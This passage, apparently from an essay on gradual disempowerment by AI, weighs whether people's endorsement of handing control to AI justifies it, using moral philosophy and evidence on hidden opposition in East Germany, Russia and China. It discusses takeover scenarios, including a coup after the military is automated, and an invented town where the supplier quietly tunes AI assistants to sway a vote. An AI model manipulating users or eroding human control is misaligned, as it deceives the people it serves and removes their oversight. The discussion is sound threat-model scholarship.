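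Governments might also restrict what these advisers can do for citizens. They already have good reasons to stop AIs from helping people build bombs, and Duvenaud expects them to be tempted to go further and block help with organising effective protests. Officials might then have AIs that did whatever they asked, while everyone else had restricted versions. A citizen's AI could give her excellent advice on tax and medicine but refuse to help her challenge the government.

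Even if everyone had good advice, they might be unable to act on it together. Duvenaud's examples are world wars, which people can see coming and fail to prevent, and companies that grow more bureaucratic although everyone inside them can see it happening. He also says that a video maker with a perfectly loyal AI could still lose viewers by switching from clickbait to more educational films, because competitors would keep making clickbait and better advice would not change the incentive to make it.

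Davidson thinks leaders could solve problems like these, because they will deal with each other repeatedly and can punish anyone who breaks an agreement. But his notes describe an obstacle that AI would not easily remove. Suppose two countries want their AIs to enforce a treaty. The first country's AI can trust the second's only after inspecting its code and training data. The second country refuses because it fears the inspecting AI will pass its secrets to a rival. Neither AI can be the first to prove itself trustworthy, so the countries never reach a deal.

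Some readers of *Gradual Disempowerment* argued that politicians would at least stop anything with obviously terrible results. One of its authors replied that much of the damage would come from competition. A chief executive who noticed that her company was doing something harmful could stop it there, but not at every rival doing the same thing.

A slow loss of control might also end suddenly. Duvenaud thinks the most likely path is that people's connection to the state gradually weakens, perhaps until much of the military is automated, and then someone seizes power in a coup or some other sudden way. People waiting for clearer evidence could then lose their chance to respond before the gradual process finished.

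The value of the extra time therefore depends on whether people understand the problem faster than they lose the means to fix it. As an invented example, suppose that an attempt to reverse the handover would have a 50% chance of success today, and that this chance halves every ten years as AI takes over more work and more of the security forces. People who organised after ten years would still have a 25% chance, but if they needed thirty years to agree that something was wrong, their chance would be about 6%, however good their advisers had become by then.

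## The case that a loss people endorse needs no reversal

The question of whether acceptance prolongs a loss of control matters most if the loss is bad for people. Some philosophers and AI researchers doubt that it has to be bad. If people know they have given up control and prefer life that way, a low reversal rate may only mean that they keep getting what they want.

### Why contentment might settle the matter

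People usually defend this view by arguing that people's own preferences determine what is good for them. In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi called this the principle of preference autonomy. Anyone who tells contented people that they need rescuing claims to know what is good for them better than they do, and colonial officials often made the same claim about the people they ruled.

Harsanyi, however, counted only what a person would want after thinking carefully with the relevant facts. His principle therefore covers only losses that people endorse, not ones they haven't noticed.

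A different argument rests on the claim that people govern themselves badly. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson describes humans as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. He thinks aligned AI, which reliably pursues what people want, could be much better in all these respects, and that refusing to hand it control could be "a grave mistake". Kulveit and colleagues warn that human decision-making might come to look like an inefficiency or a security risk. Davidson thinks that view would be reasonable, and compares human rule to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

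Davidson adds that a handover could increase people's effective control. This fits Chin and colleagues' definition of control, which is about achieving one's goals. Under that definition, people who want clean rivers and low crime gain control if they get both only after an AI takes over. Davidson cares much more about whether decisions are good for people, or are what they would have wanted, than about who makes them. His argument depends on strong evidence that the AI is deeply aligned, which he says must mean more than that it isn't trying to kill everyone.

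80,000 Hours worries about disempowerment but grants that some versions "could look like a utopia", in which people flourish under benevolent AI systems that manage society expertly. People might also decide one day to leave the future to AI systems they consider worthy descendants. The danger 80,000 Hours describes is an unintentional handover that few people would endorse.

Good institutions also last because people endorse them. Swiss women won the vote in federal elections in 1971, and no serious movement wants to take it away. Their children grew up thinking it normal, and many of the men who voted against it have died. Nearly every step of the argument that accepted losses last longer applies to this gain too. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls treated the support of people who grow up under a conception of justice as a reason to favour it.

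So when a loss of control lasts because people endorse it, its lasting is not evidence that it harms them, or that it benefits them, since the subjects La Boétie described also grew up thinking their servitude was normal. To tell harm from benefit, we have to know something about the endorsement itself.

### Wants that shrink to fit

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If the fox's preferences determine what is good for it, keeping the grapes away does it no harm. Elster objects that the fox dislikes the grapes only because it can't have them, so its dislike cannot justify keeping them out of reach.

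Not every change of this kind is suspect. Elster distinguishes adaptive preferences, which form without the person intending it, from deliberate efforts to want less and from preferences learned through experience. Someone who has lived in both a city and a village and prefers the village will probably still prefer it when offered a flat in the city, whereas an adaptive preference tends to reverse when the missing option returns. This suggests testing a population's claim that it does not want self-government by offering it back and seeing whether people still refuse it. The test is possible only if self-government is still available.

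The economist Amartya Sen compared how much illness people report in places with very different medical care. Residents of Kerala, where literacy is high and people live long lives by Indian standards, report more illness than residents of Bihar, where care is poor and lives are shorter. Americans report more than either. Going by these reports, Bihar would be the healthiest of the three. Sen concludes that self-reports can badly mislead unless we take account of people's education and their access to doctors and medical information.

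The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes a similar case in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Women in a desert region of Andhra Pradesh were malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but they did not consider themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. They became much more discontented after a government programme told them otherwise.

But the health statistics are open to dispute. In *Are Self-Reports of Health and Morbidities in Developing Countries Misleading?*, Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009) used Indian survey data to test whether deprived people under-report illness, and found that people with no education reported more ill health than the best educated. Keralans may report more illness partly because their doctors diagnose more of it. Deprivation can keep people from noticing their own problems, but not so reliably that an outsider can discount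 whatever poor people say.

Serene Khader, another philosopher, gives a further reason for caution in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). A woman who eats last and least in her household may want more food but give it up to keep the goodwill of a husband whose land she depends on. An outsider could wrongly conclude that she has learned to think she deserves less. In that case her judgement is sound, and she needs land of her own rather than a lesson in self-respect. Khader treats a preference as adaptive only if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, formed in bad conditions, and would probably change in better ones. Even when a preference seems to meet these conditions, she wants outsiders to treat their judgement as a suspicion to discuss with the person.

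Khader's conditions are hard to apply to relative disempowerment, because the people affected stay comfortable. People agree that hunger is bad, but they disagree about whether lacking political control is bad for someone who is healthy, rich and content. Nussbaum includes political participation in her list of central human capabilities, but a person who prefers AI rule could reply that by including it she assumes what she needs to show. The possibility of adaptive preferences is therefore a reason to check whether comfortable people's approval is sound, but not to assume that it is unsound.

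### A kind master is still a master

The philosopher Philip Pettit has an objection that applies even if people's approval is sincere and well informed. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), he defends the republican idea that people are free only if they are not subject to anyone else's will, even a benevolent person's. He calls this freedom as non-domination.

Pettit develops his account of freedom from two weaker ones. Thomas Hobbes thought people are unfree only when something stops them doing what they want. If so, a prisoner could free himself by learning to enjoy prison. To avoid this, Isaiah Berlin concluded that a free person must have every option open, including those she doesn't want. Pettit thinks this is still too weak, because someone else might have the power to remove any of those options at will. Even if he never does, she can choose as she likes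 only because he lets her. This was true of a Roman slave with a kindly master, and it is true of an employee whose boss can legally fire her on a whim. Pettit's rough test is whether people can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

A contented population under a powerful AI could easily fail this check. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak said that people want to be "the family pet" and always have someone looking after them. By Pettit's definition, a pet is unfree even if its owner loves it and it enjoys its life.

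In *Freedom, AI and God*, the philosopher Morgan Luck (2024) quotes Wozniak's remark in a partial defence of such an arrangement. Luck points out that God, as many believers imagine him, could interfere in anyone's life without permission, and no one could remove him from power. If domination by a benevolent AI is reason enough to wish that it never exists, people should also wish that there is no God, which many who value freedom would not accept.

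Luck also imagines a future in which technology makes people so decadent that they decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In one version, a friendly AI cannot act against human interests, so the massacre goes ahead. In the other, the AI stops it. He thinks the second future is better even though the AI dominates people, and he compares this domination to parents' power over their children. He concludes that we should want as much freedom as we can have while still letting a good agent step in when that is right. He is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be such an agent.

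In Luck's example, people want the war and the AI overrules them, so it supports rule by a good agent whether or not anyone endorses it, rather than the idea that people's approval settles the matter. Davidson's case for a handover also relies partly on the quality of the AI. The third position therefore has two justifications, people's endorsement and the AI's quality, which conflict if people change their minds. If the AI would then give up its power, it remains subject to their will, and Pettit does not object to a constraint that people control. If it would keep its power, their endorsement was not what justified its rule.

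People might still accept domination because they think what they gain is worth it. Pettit allows that freedom is not the only value, and a patient with no other hope of treatment might reasonably put herself in the care of a doctor who is accountable to nobody.

### When power over people disempowers them

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the Oxford philosopher Bales (2024) considers the related question of when power for AI would disempower people. Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, in which a basketball coach decides how her players train and who plays where. She has power over them, but they consent to it and she uses it to develop their skills and careers, so it would be odd to say that she disempowers them.

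Bales therefore separates three ways AI could disempower people. In domination, AI has illegitimate power over them. In incapacitation, they lose the ability to build good lives, for example because they cannot get food or shelter. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation.

An AI that people appointed and that ruled for their benefit might be more like the coach than a tyrant. Bales thinks the motive matters. If an AI had power over people and paid them well, but only to serve its own ends, he would still call this domination, though the benefits might outweigh the harm.

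Disenfranchisement is harder to judge. Bales imagines people keeping most of Earth's resources and running a flourishing society here, while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build their own civilisation. No one on Earth would have to be worse off, and most might be delighted. Bales leaves open whether this counts as disempowerment, because he thinks the answer depends partly on whether the outcome is undesirable. That depends in part on whether the AI civilisation would be morally good, and people on Earth could be wrong about this, as in Ord's "desired dystopia". Bales also separates whether people should create such AI systems from what they should do once the systems exist. If the systems had moral status and vastly outnumbered people, it might be fair for them to have most of the influence, but that would not show that people should have created them.

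Bales mostly discusses AI systems that seize power and have no concern for human welfare, so his categories apply to a voluntary handover better than his conclusions do. He also does not mention that the players in his coaching example can leave the team, which probably affects how we judge the example.

### Selling the right to choose again

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill made a similar point in *On Liberty* (1859). He opposed almost all interference with choices that affect only the person who makes them, but he thought the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery.

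Mill reasons that we normally leave people alone because their choices are evidence of what they find desirable, or at least bearable. Each day a man stays in a hard job is new evidence that he prefers it to the alternatives. If he sells himself into slavery, he gives up every later choice. His staying is then no longer evidence of what he prefers, because he cannot leave. Mill concludes that freedom does not include being "free not to be free".

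This is a problem for anyone who defends an irreversible handover on the grounds that people are content with it. The original vote is evidence of what people wanted at the time, but twenty years without objection would be further evidence only if they could have reversed the handover.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick disagreed with Mill, arguing in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a free system would allow people to sell themselves into slavery. But Nozick was describing a person who sells only himself. A society that permanently hands over control also binds everyone who voted against it and everyone not yet born.

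Mill also accepts that ordinary life constantly requires people to agree to some limits on their freedom. Mortgages, employment contracts and constitutions all impose such limits. A town that hires an AI for four years has not done anything like selling itself into slavery, but its position becomes more like a slave's as the AI becomes harder to dismiss.

### Three tests of endorsement

These arguments suggest three tests for telling sound endorsement from manufactured endorsement: whether people were informed, whether they would accept how they came to want the loss, and whether they can still leave. The tests cover the present, past and future of a choice, respectively. *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, a conference paper about willing slaves and deferential housewives, uses a similar division to detect oppressive upbringing without ruling out certain ways of life.

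The least controversial test is whether people are informed, since Harsanyi required this too. They need to know what they have given up, who holds it now, and what it would take to get it back.

The philosopher John Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, argued that whether a desire is someone's own depends on how it was formed. Fitting with her other desires is not enough, because brainwashers could condition a person so thoroughly that all her desires agree with one another for her whole life. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Christman's conditions. The person did not resist the desire's development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

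Mele noticed a gap in Christman's condition, which required people to be rational only when reflecting on how a desire arose. Someone could form a desire sensibly and still hold it decades later, when the reasons for it have gone. Christman told Mele in correspondence that he wanted the condition to cover a person's present rationality too.

A more serious difficulty is that manipulation may affect the reflection that is supposed to detect it. Christman discusses this problem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003). If each judgement needs a higher one to approve it, the checking never ends. Christman's ban on influences that inhibit reflection is meant to stop this regress, and Christman (2025), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, doubts that the oppressed people in the standard examples would satisfy it.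 Some critics want a stricter rule, under which nobody who lives under another's command is autonomous, even if she freely chose to. Christman objects in the encyclopedia entry that this would reserve autonomy for lives the theorist approves of, which is close to Khader's worry.

AI makes it harder to examine how a person came to want something. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, argue that harm from AI companions usually comes from the whole course of a relationship rather than from single replies, each of which may be warm and reasonable. The system can gradually take over a user's decisions, or influence them without the user realising. A user who examined any single conversation might find nothing to resist, so she would have to consider the pattern across conversations.

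An arrangement passes the exit test only if people have a legal right to end it, can manage without it, and would not be punished for trying to end it.

### A town that votes to let an AI run it

Suppose a town of 30,000 people votes on whether to replace its council with an AI that would set the budget, grant building permits, assign school places and direct the police. During a two-year trial, taxes fall and the buses start to run on time. The proposal passes with 70% of the vote, and in a survey twenty years later, 92% of residents approve.

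When they vote, residents know a lot about how well the AI performs. But the contract lets the supplier change the AI's goals in a software update, and the official leaflet doesn't mention this. Voters therefore approve the AI without knowing that the supplier is, in Pettit's terms, a doorkeeper. Their endorsement fails the information test, but the town could fix this by publishing the clause and voting again.

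The residents' preference for the AI has a mixed history. The old council took bribes for years, and many residents had given up on governing themselves. Elster might suspect sour grapes and ask whether they would still choose the AI over an honest council. Khader might answer that no honest council was on offer, and that voting for the AI was therefore sensible. Residents also asked their AI assistants about the referendum. Their endorsement could pass Christman's test if the assistants presented both sides fairly. It would fail if the company that made the AI had also made the assistants and quietly tuned them to favour a yes vote, since most residents would presumably have objected had they known.

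After twenty years, about a third of the voters have attended schools where the AI chose the lessons. That alone cannot invalidate their approval. Somebody chooses every child's lessons, so if this ruled out autonomy, nearly no adult would be autonomous and the concept would be useless. It matters more whether the lessons explained how the council used to work, and whether pupils heard the best arguments for bringing it back.

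Residents' ability to leave the arrangement changes most. The town's charter lets them dismiss the AI at a referendum every four years. In the first year this would be easy, because the former clerks still live nearby and could have the council running again in six months. After twenty years the clerks have retired, no one else has ever drawn up a budget, and only the AI can interpret the records. Restoring the council would take five years, and nobody could promise that the water supply would keep working in the meantime. The charter has not changed, but a vote to keep the AI is now a much poorer measure of whether people like it. So although approval has risen by 22 percentage points, it is now weaker evidence that the arrangement is good for them.

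The 30% who voted no never endorsed the handover. Their position is easier to defend if they can move to the next town, but that only helps as long as the next town has a council. If every town made the same choice, nobody could leave this way.

The town could preserve its ability to run without the AI, though this would take some money and effort. It might employ a few people who know how to run the town, keep records they can read, and switch the AI off for two weeks a year to make sure they can cope. Residents who prefer the AI would lose little except two weeks of late buses. They might still get tired of the disruption and vote to end the exercise. Mill's argument would apply more strongly to that vote than to the original one, because ending the exercise would make every later choice harder.

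## Is the acceptance sincere or concealed?

In the example of the town run by an AI, 92% of residents said in a survey that they approved, and their answers were assumed to be sincere. But people who fear a landlord, an employer or the police may claim to like an arrangement they would end if they could. Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when people respond to social or political pressure by publicly stating a view they do not privately hold.

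People who appear to accept those in power may oppose them in private, in what James Scott called "hidden transcripts." That opposition can become public all at once, as it did in Chile, whereas sincere approval should survive a shock.

### Ten people and a protest

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, argued that people who dislike their government hide their dislike while the opposition seems weak, so a government that looks secure can lose its support after a minor event. He applied the theory to Eastern Europe in *Now Out of Never* (1991), using an imaginary society of ten people.

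Someone who privately objects weighs the risk of being punished for protesting, which falls as the crowd grows, against the discomfort of hiding the objection, which bothers some people more than others. Together these set each person's threshold, the share of the population that must already be protesting before he or she will join in.

Suppose the ten thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. The first person protests whatever anyone else does, so 10% of the population is protesting. The next two people will protest only if 20% already are, so they stay at home, and so does everyone else. The government sees one protester and nine citizens who appear content.

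Now suppose the police insult the second person, whose threshold drops from 20% to 10%. One protester is now enough for her to join, and when she does, the share rises to 20%. That brings out the third person, which raises the share to 30% and brings out the fourth. The protest keeps growing until it reaches 90%, and only the last person stays at home. Eight of the nine protesters have the same opinion of the government and the same threshold as the day before.

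If the last eight people are sincere supporters who would never protest, the same insult has little effect. The second person joins the first, and the protest stops at 20%.

However, a protest that stops at 20% does not prove that the other eight people are sincere. In another of Kuran's examples, only the third person's threshold changes, from 20% to 30%. The protest again stops at two people, although most of those at home would join a bigger crowd.

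| Thresholds of the ten people | Share who end up protesting |
|---|---|
| 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 (before the insult) | 10% |
| 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 90% |
| 0, 10, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 20% |
| 0, 10, and eight people who never protest | 20% |

Widespread opposition can exist even when nobody protests. Josh Tucker, a political scientist quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Tunisia… Egypt… Yemen…* (2011), describes a case in which nobody will protest first. One person will join after seeing one protester, another after seeing two, another after seeing three, and so on. The streets stay empty until some private outrage sends one person out, and then everyone follows.

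Nobody can observe thresholds in advance, so the model is hard to test. Kuran accepts this and predicts that revolutions will continue to surprise the world. Macy and Evtushenko list studies that have used threshold models and related ideas to explain events as varied as audience booing, failed share offerings and the fall of governments. A model this flexible can explain almost any surprise afterwards, so its fit with a particular revolution is only modest evidence for it.

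### East Germany in 1989

In May 1989 the East German government announced that almost 99% of voters had backed the official list in local elections. The American political scientist Daniel Drezner, who was in East Berlin that autumn, recalls noticing no sign that the regime was in trouble (One Free Korea, *Daniel Drezner, on the fall of the Berlin Wall*, 2014). The Stasi, the secret police, had about 90,000 full-time staff and estimated that there were only a few hundred activists in all of Leipzig.

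The protests grew out of weekly prayers in Leipzig. On 9 October about 70,000 people there chanted "We are the people!" while heavily armed police stood by, according to Commonweal. The authorities had mobilised a force of 8,000, The New York Review of Books reports, but it did not attack the crowd. About a week later Egon Krenz, who preferred concessions to violence, ousted the country's leader, Erich Honecker. Krenz's government published a draft travel law on 6 November. People saw that it would change almost nothing, and half a million protested in Leipzig, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. The Berlin Wall opened three days after the draft was published.

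Historians disagree about how much anyone planned this. *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* argues that no group organised the gathering of 9 October. But the German Times' *Germany is celebrating the 30th anniversary of the Peaceful Revolution* says that opposition groups had been meeting illegally in Leipzig for years, and that marching after Monday prayers was their idea. Kuran's model is consistent with both accounts. The organisers were the people with very low thresholds, and once they were in the street, the crowd could grow without anyone directing it.

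In March 1990, in East Germany's first free national election, the renamed communist party won about 16% of the vote. The fall from 99% is an imperfect measure of how many people had been pretending, because voters were also choosing how quickly to join a richer West Germany. Some who had been fairly content with the old system might still have preferred to join. Later testimony is also unreliable because, as Kuran points out, former supporters of the old regime have good reason after a revolution to say that they always opposed it.

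Some of the regime's support had also been sincere and then faded. A youth research institute in Leipzig found in confidential surveys that young people's identification with the state fell sharply in the late 1980s. People had also become less afraid. Soviet tanks had crushed an East German uprising in 1953, but in 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev kept the Soviet troops in their barracks. To that extent, East Germany was a coerced society that changed when the force behind it weakened.

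Widespread pretence made the end of the East German state sudden, but the state had by then lasted forty years. A regime that people secretly hate can have a low reversal rate, meaning a low chance of falling in any given year, and still collapse within weeks when it does fall.

### How a list experiment hides individual answers

Survey researchers have tried to measure concealed opposition without waiting for a revolution to reveal it. In a list experiment, they divide people at random into two groups. One group sees a short list of harmless items, and the other sees the same list plus a sensitive one. Everyone says how many items they agree with, but not which. The difference between the two groups' average answers estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive item.

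*Is Putin's popularity real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) used this method in Russia in early 2015. The control group saw the names of three politicians, and the treatment group saw the same three plus Vladimir Putin. Respondents said only how many they supported, so an answer of two out of four did not show whether Putin was one of them. In January the control group supported 1.11 politicians on average and the treatment group 1.92. The difference, 0.81, implies that 81% of Russians supported Putin, compared with 86% who said so when asked directly. The gap between the two percentages was too small to rule out chance.

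The method does not protect someone who supports none of the four, because answering "none" reveals that she does not support Putin. If she is frightened, she might say "one", which would make the estimate of his support too high. This was a serious concern because many Russian politicians are unpopular, but Frye and colleagues found little evidence that it had distorted their results much.

The team repeated the experiment between 2020 and 2022, after the Russian state had become more repressive. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) reports much larger gaps, of 9 to 23 percentage points in 2020 and 2021. At face value, these results meant that Putin's true support might be below 50%.

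But the researchers also found the gaps in placebo experiments about people whom Russians could safely criticise or praise. These included Fidel Castro of Cuba, the dead Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and the businessman Pavel Grudinin, a former Communist candidate for president.

| Survey | Person | Direct question | List experiment | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Putin | 86% | 81% | 5 |
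| 2015 | Castro | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| March 2021 | Putin | 63% | 40% and 44% (two lists) | 23 and 19 |
| March 2021 | Castro | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| June 2021 | Putin | 69% | 46% and 48% (two lists) | 23 and 21 |
| June 2021 | Brezhnev | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| June 2021 | Grudinin | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| June 2022 | Putin | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| June 2022 | Castro | 54% | 40% | 14 |

The likely explanation is that people undercount when a list gets longer, an error survey researchers call artificial deflation. This lowers the estimate of support just as hidden opposition would, so a researcher who skipped the placebo could easily mistake the error for hidden opposition.

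Fear could explain the gaps only if Russians were roughly as nervous about saying they didn't support Castro as about saying they didn't support Putin, yet comfortable admitting support for Alexei Navalny, the opposition leader whom the authorities had just arrested. About a fifth of respondents said directly that they supported Navalny, and the estimate from the lists was about the same. Frye and colleagues think it more plausible that Putin was about as popular as the polls suggested, though they do not rule out some concealment. Subtracting Castro's gap from Putin's in June 2022 leaves 7 points that fear might explain. But the margin of error on each gap is about 9 points, and when the team used lists of statements instead of names, the gap was slightly larger for Castro than for Putin.

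Sincere approval can also be unstable. In Levada Center polls, Putin's approval rating on the direct question fell from 86% to 63% between 2015 and 2020, then rose to 84% after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. IStories (2024) reports that it was 85 to 87% in 2024. If those answers were mostly honest, tens of millions of people changed their minds within a few years without any cascade of hidden opposition.

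### Support for the Chinese Communist Party

The evidence for concealment is stronger in China. Carter, Carter and Schick, in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, report that more than 90% of respondents supported the Chinese Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50 to 70% did so in list experiments. They treat the lower figures as an upper limit on true support, because some people may not trust even a list experiment to hide their answers. They also estimate that fear of repression keeps about 40% of citizens from joining protests against the regime. This is unusually direct evidence about the thresholds in Kuran's model, although it does not show how large a crowd would overcome that fear.

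Other researchers have found gaps of very different sizes. The anthropologist Jason Hickel collects their results in *Support for government in China*. A 2016 study by Wenfang Tang found that trust in the national government was only 4 points lower in a list experiment than in direct answers. Later studies put trust in or support for the national leadership between 62% and 77%. For one of these, *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (2018), Robinson and Tannenberg ran four list experiments in an online survey. By Hickel's account, they found that 66% had confidence in the national government.

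The Russian placebo results are a reason for caution about all these figures. True support in China is higher than the lists imply if respondents there also undercount longer lists, and lower if some are still too afraid to answer honestly. The two errors might cancel out, but nobody can assume they do.

*In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) doesn't use lists, but compares how often people refuse to answer or say "don't know" when asked to judge their government with how often they do so on harmless political questions. A large difference suggests that people are holding back. But this method detects only people who avoid answering, so it counts a frightened person who says "I trust the government" as a supporter.

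The same paper mentions experiments in which Chinese citizens did not give more politically correct answers when told that a survey had links to the Communist Party. They might have been answering honestly, or they might have assumed that the party could read any survey.

Even the lowest estimate from the list experiments implies that about half of Chinese citizens support the party. But if 90% claim to support it and 70% really do, roughly 200 million adults are concealing their views. Both groups are too large to ignore when predicting how the country would respond to a shock.

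### Quiet after defeat in an Appalachian valley

A list experiment assumes that people have an opinion and may be hiding it. After enough defeats, though, people may stop making demands even in their own minds. Gaventa's *Power and Powerlessness* (1980) describes how this happened in the Clear Fork Valley, a coal-mining area on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee. *Extending Gaventa* notes that a single company, the American Association, held most of the valley's land and coal. The valley was rich in minerals and its residents were very poor, yet for long periods they hardly challenged the company. Many outsiders took their quiet for consent or blamed it on a fatalistic mountain culture.

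John Gaventa, a political sociologist, looked for the cause in the valley's history, using the three forms of power that Lukes distinguishes. The company first won open contests over land in the late nineteenth century, with money and lawyers that residents could not match. It then controlled jobs and homes, so anyone who complained could lose both, and land ownership rarely became a public issue. After several generations of defeat, residents no longer expected to win anything. Gaventa thought withdrawing also spared them the pain of feeling powerless.

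His account weakens step 2 of the six-step argument, the claim that coercion takes effort and resources for as long as it lasts. In the valley, the company seldom had to punish anyone, because people remembered what had happened to those who resisted earlier. A ruler might therefore coerce people once and benefit for decades.

Gaventa tested for consent by watching what people did when an opportunity to act appeared. In the early 1970s, residents of the valley began to organise over strip mining, low taxes on company land and the lack of health care. People who sincerely approved of their situation would have had little reason to do so. The residents had accepted their situation out of resignation, and were neither content with it nor hiding a plan to resist.

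Gaventa's book cannot show how common this pattern is, because he studied only one valley and chose it for its high inequality. Outsiders can also miss resistance that is already happening. Gaventa (2019), in *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, argues that commentators who used cultural stereotypes to explain rural support for Donald Trump overlooked widespread grassroots activism in the same region.

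### Do the worst-off defend the system most?

The psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji suggested in 1994 that many people's acceptance is sincere, even when the arrangement harms them. According to their system justification theory, people want to believe that their society is fair, because depending on an unfair one is distressing. They may therefore adopt flattering beliefs about those above them and unflattering ones about themselves.

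In 2003 Jost and several colleagues argued for the bolder claim that the worst-off would defend the system most, because they have the most distress to explain away. They supported it with American survey data in which, for example, poorer respondents were more likely than richer ones to say that large pay differences are necessary to make people work hard.

This claim implies that acceptance is most secure where grievance is greatest, but the psychologist Mark Brandt found in 2013 that the effect Jost and colleagues reported was not robust. He used data on about 150,000 people from two long-running American surveys and the World Values Survey, which covers dozens of countries. He compared how much higher- and lower-status groups, as measured by things such as income and education, trusted the government and other institutions. In most comparisons, the lower-status group trusted them less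 or there was practically no difference. He also found little sign that the effect was stronger in more unequal countries.

His results do not refute the milder claim that some disadvantaged people sincerely support the system. Where he found no difference, poor people trusted institutions about as much as rich people did, which is surprising if people simply support whatever benefits them. We cannot tell why from surveys, since some poor respondents may have been justifying the system, while others may have thought it was improving or that any alternative would be worse.

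Dependence may matter more than poverty. In a 2015 survey by Jojanneke van der Toorn and colleagues, including Jost, American employees who depended more on their jobs financially saw their supervisors as more legitimate. In experiments, people who had been led to feel powerless also defended the social system more. The survey cannot show whether the dependence or the view of supervisors came first, and psychologists have often failed to replicate experiments that briefly induce a feeling. But if the finding holds, people who lived on payments from an automated economy might come to see whoever controlled the payments as entitled to that control.

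### Why calm is a poor guide

In a quiet country, some people support the government, some pretend to, and others have given up. Even a perfect survey of private opinion would not predict when the regime would fall, because in Kuran's examples a slight difference in one person's threshold for joining the opposition can separate a tiny protest from a revolution.

Sincere support also depends partly on what people think others believe. *Endogenous Popularity* (2024) used four surveys in Russia to test whether giving people different information about Putin's popularity changes their support for him. It did, and list experiments suggested that the change was genuine. Pretence can therefore create sincere support, because people who pretend make the leader look more popular. If they began to speak honestly, some sincere supporters might change their minds too, so sincerity does not fully protect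 a regime from a cascade.

Concealed opposition might die out over time. Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies* says that "unthinkable" ideas may eventually become "unthought". A parent who hides her criticism of the government to keep her children safe may raise children who obey it willingly, like the subjects La Boétie described.

What people do when refusing becomes easier is better evidence of whether their acceptance is sincere than how calm they are. A secret ballot, an amnesty or an open border can show how many would prefer something else. More than two and a half million people left East Germany before its government closed the border in Berlin in 1961. But many of them were probably the people most likely to protest, so their leaving could make the country quieter even if nobody who stayed became more content.

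## Can people's wants and expectations be reshaped for good?

Sincere acceptance of a loss of control lasts only as long as the wants and beliefs behind it. If those wants fade when nobody promotes them, the arrangement may be less secure than it looks. That would also weaken step 4 of the durability argument, which relies on children taking the arrangement for granted. The best evidence comes from China, where the state works hard to shape opinion, and from East Germany, where a state that had done so for decades disappeared in 1990.

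### New textbooks in China

Between 2004 and 2010, nearly all of China's provinces introduced new politics textbooks in their high schools. The chair of the committee that rewrote them predicted they would "influence an entire generation of young people". The new books presented the rule of law as the source of the government's authority and blamed unregulated markets for inequality. They also taught that political participation is orderly only under Communist Party leadership.

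Provinces switched to the new books in different years, each starting with a single entering class. Two people who started high school a year apart in the same province could therefore study quite different books. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, used these differences in timing to measure the books' effects. In 2013 they surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates from 29 provinces. Within each province, they compared the opinions of students who had used the old books with those of students who had used the new ones, adjusting for differences in opinion between the same year groups elsewhere.

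Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, thought bribery was less common and rated China as more democratic. They were also more sceptical of free markets and of democracy without limits. The typical shift was 10 to 20% of a standard deviation, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to roughly the 54th to 58th. Their trust in banks, foreign investors and non-governmental organisations did not change, so the books had not made them more trusting in general.

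The government did not get everything it wanted. Students' sense of national and ethnic identity hardly changed, and their support for protecting the environment fell slightly, if at all. They were less likely to own shares or bonds, but no more or less active in politics.

The evidence suggests that the students were not just repeating what they had learned for an exam. The survey avoided exam-style questions, and the answers varied widely. About 65% of respondents rated their trust in local government at three or lower out of five, so they were probably not trying to please the authorities. They had also left high school one to four years earlier, so the effect had lasted beyond the exams.

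Fewer than a fifth of Peking University's undergraduates responded to the survey. When the team later surveyed 347 students who had not taken part, the effects were in the same direction on eight of twelve measures. The university's students are also unusually good at learning from textbooks and unusually liberal, which could bias the results in either direction.

The study's main limitation as evidence of durability is that the students still lived under the government that had commissioned the books. Newspapers and television continued to carry similar messages, so the study can't show how much of the effect would have lasted without them. It also compares one official textbook with another, and political schooling as a whole may have a much larger effect than the difference between two versions of it.

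### Free access to blocked news

A government can also shape what people believe by restricting what they read. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested whether lifting the restriction undoes this. They recruited 1,807 students at two universities in Beijing in late 2015. Of these, 331 already used software to get around China's internet censorship. Chen and Yang randomly gave about two-thirds of the others a free 18-month subscription to a fast and reliable tool for doing so.

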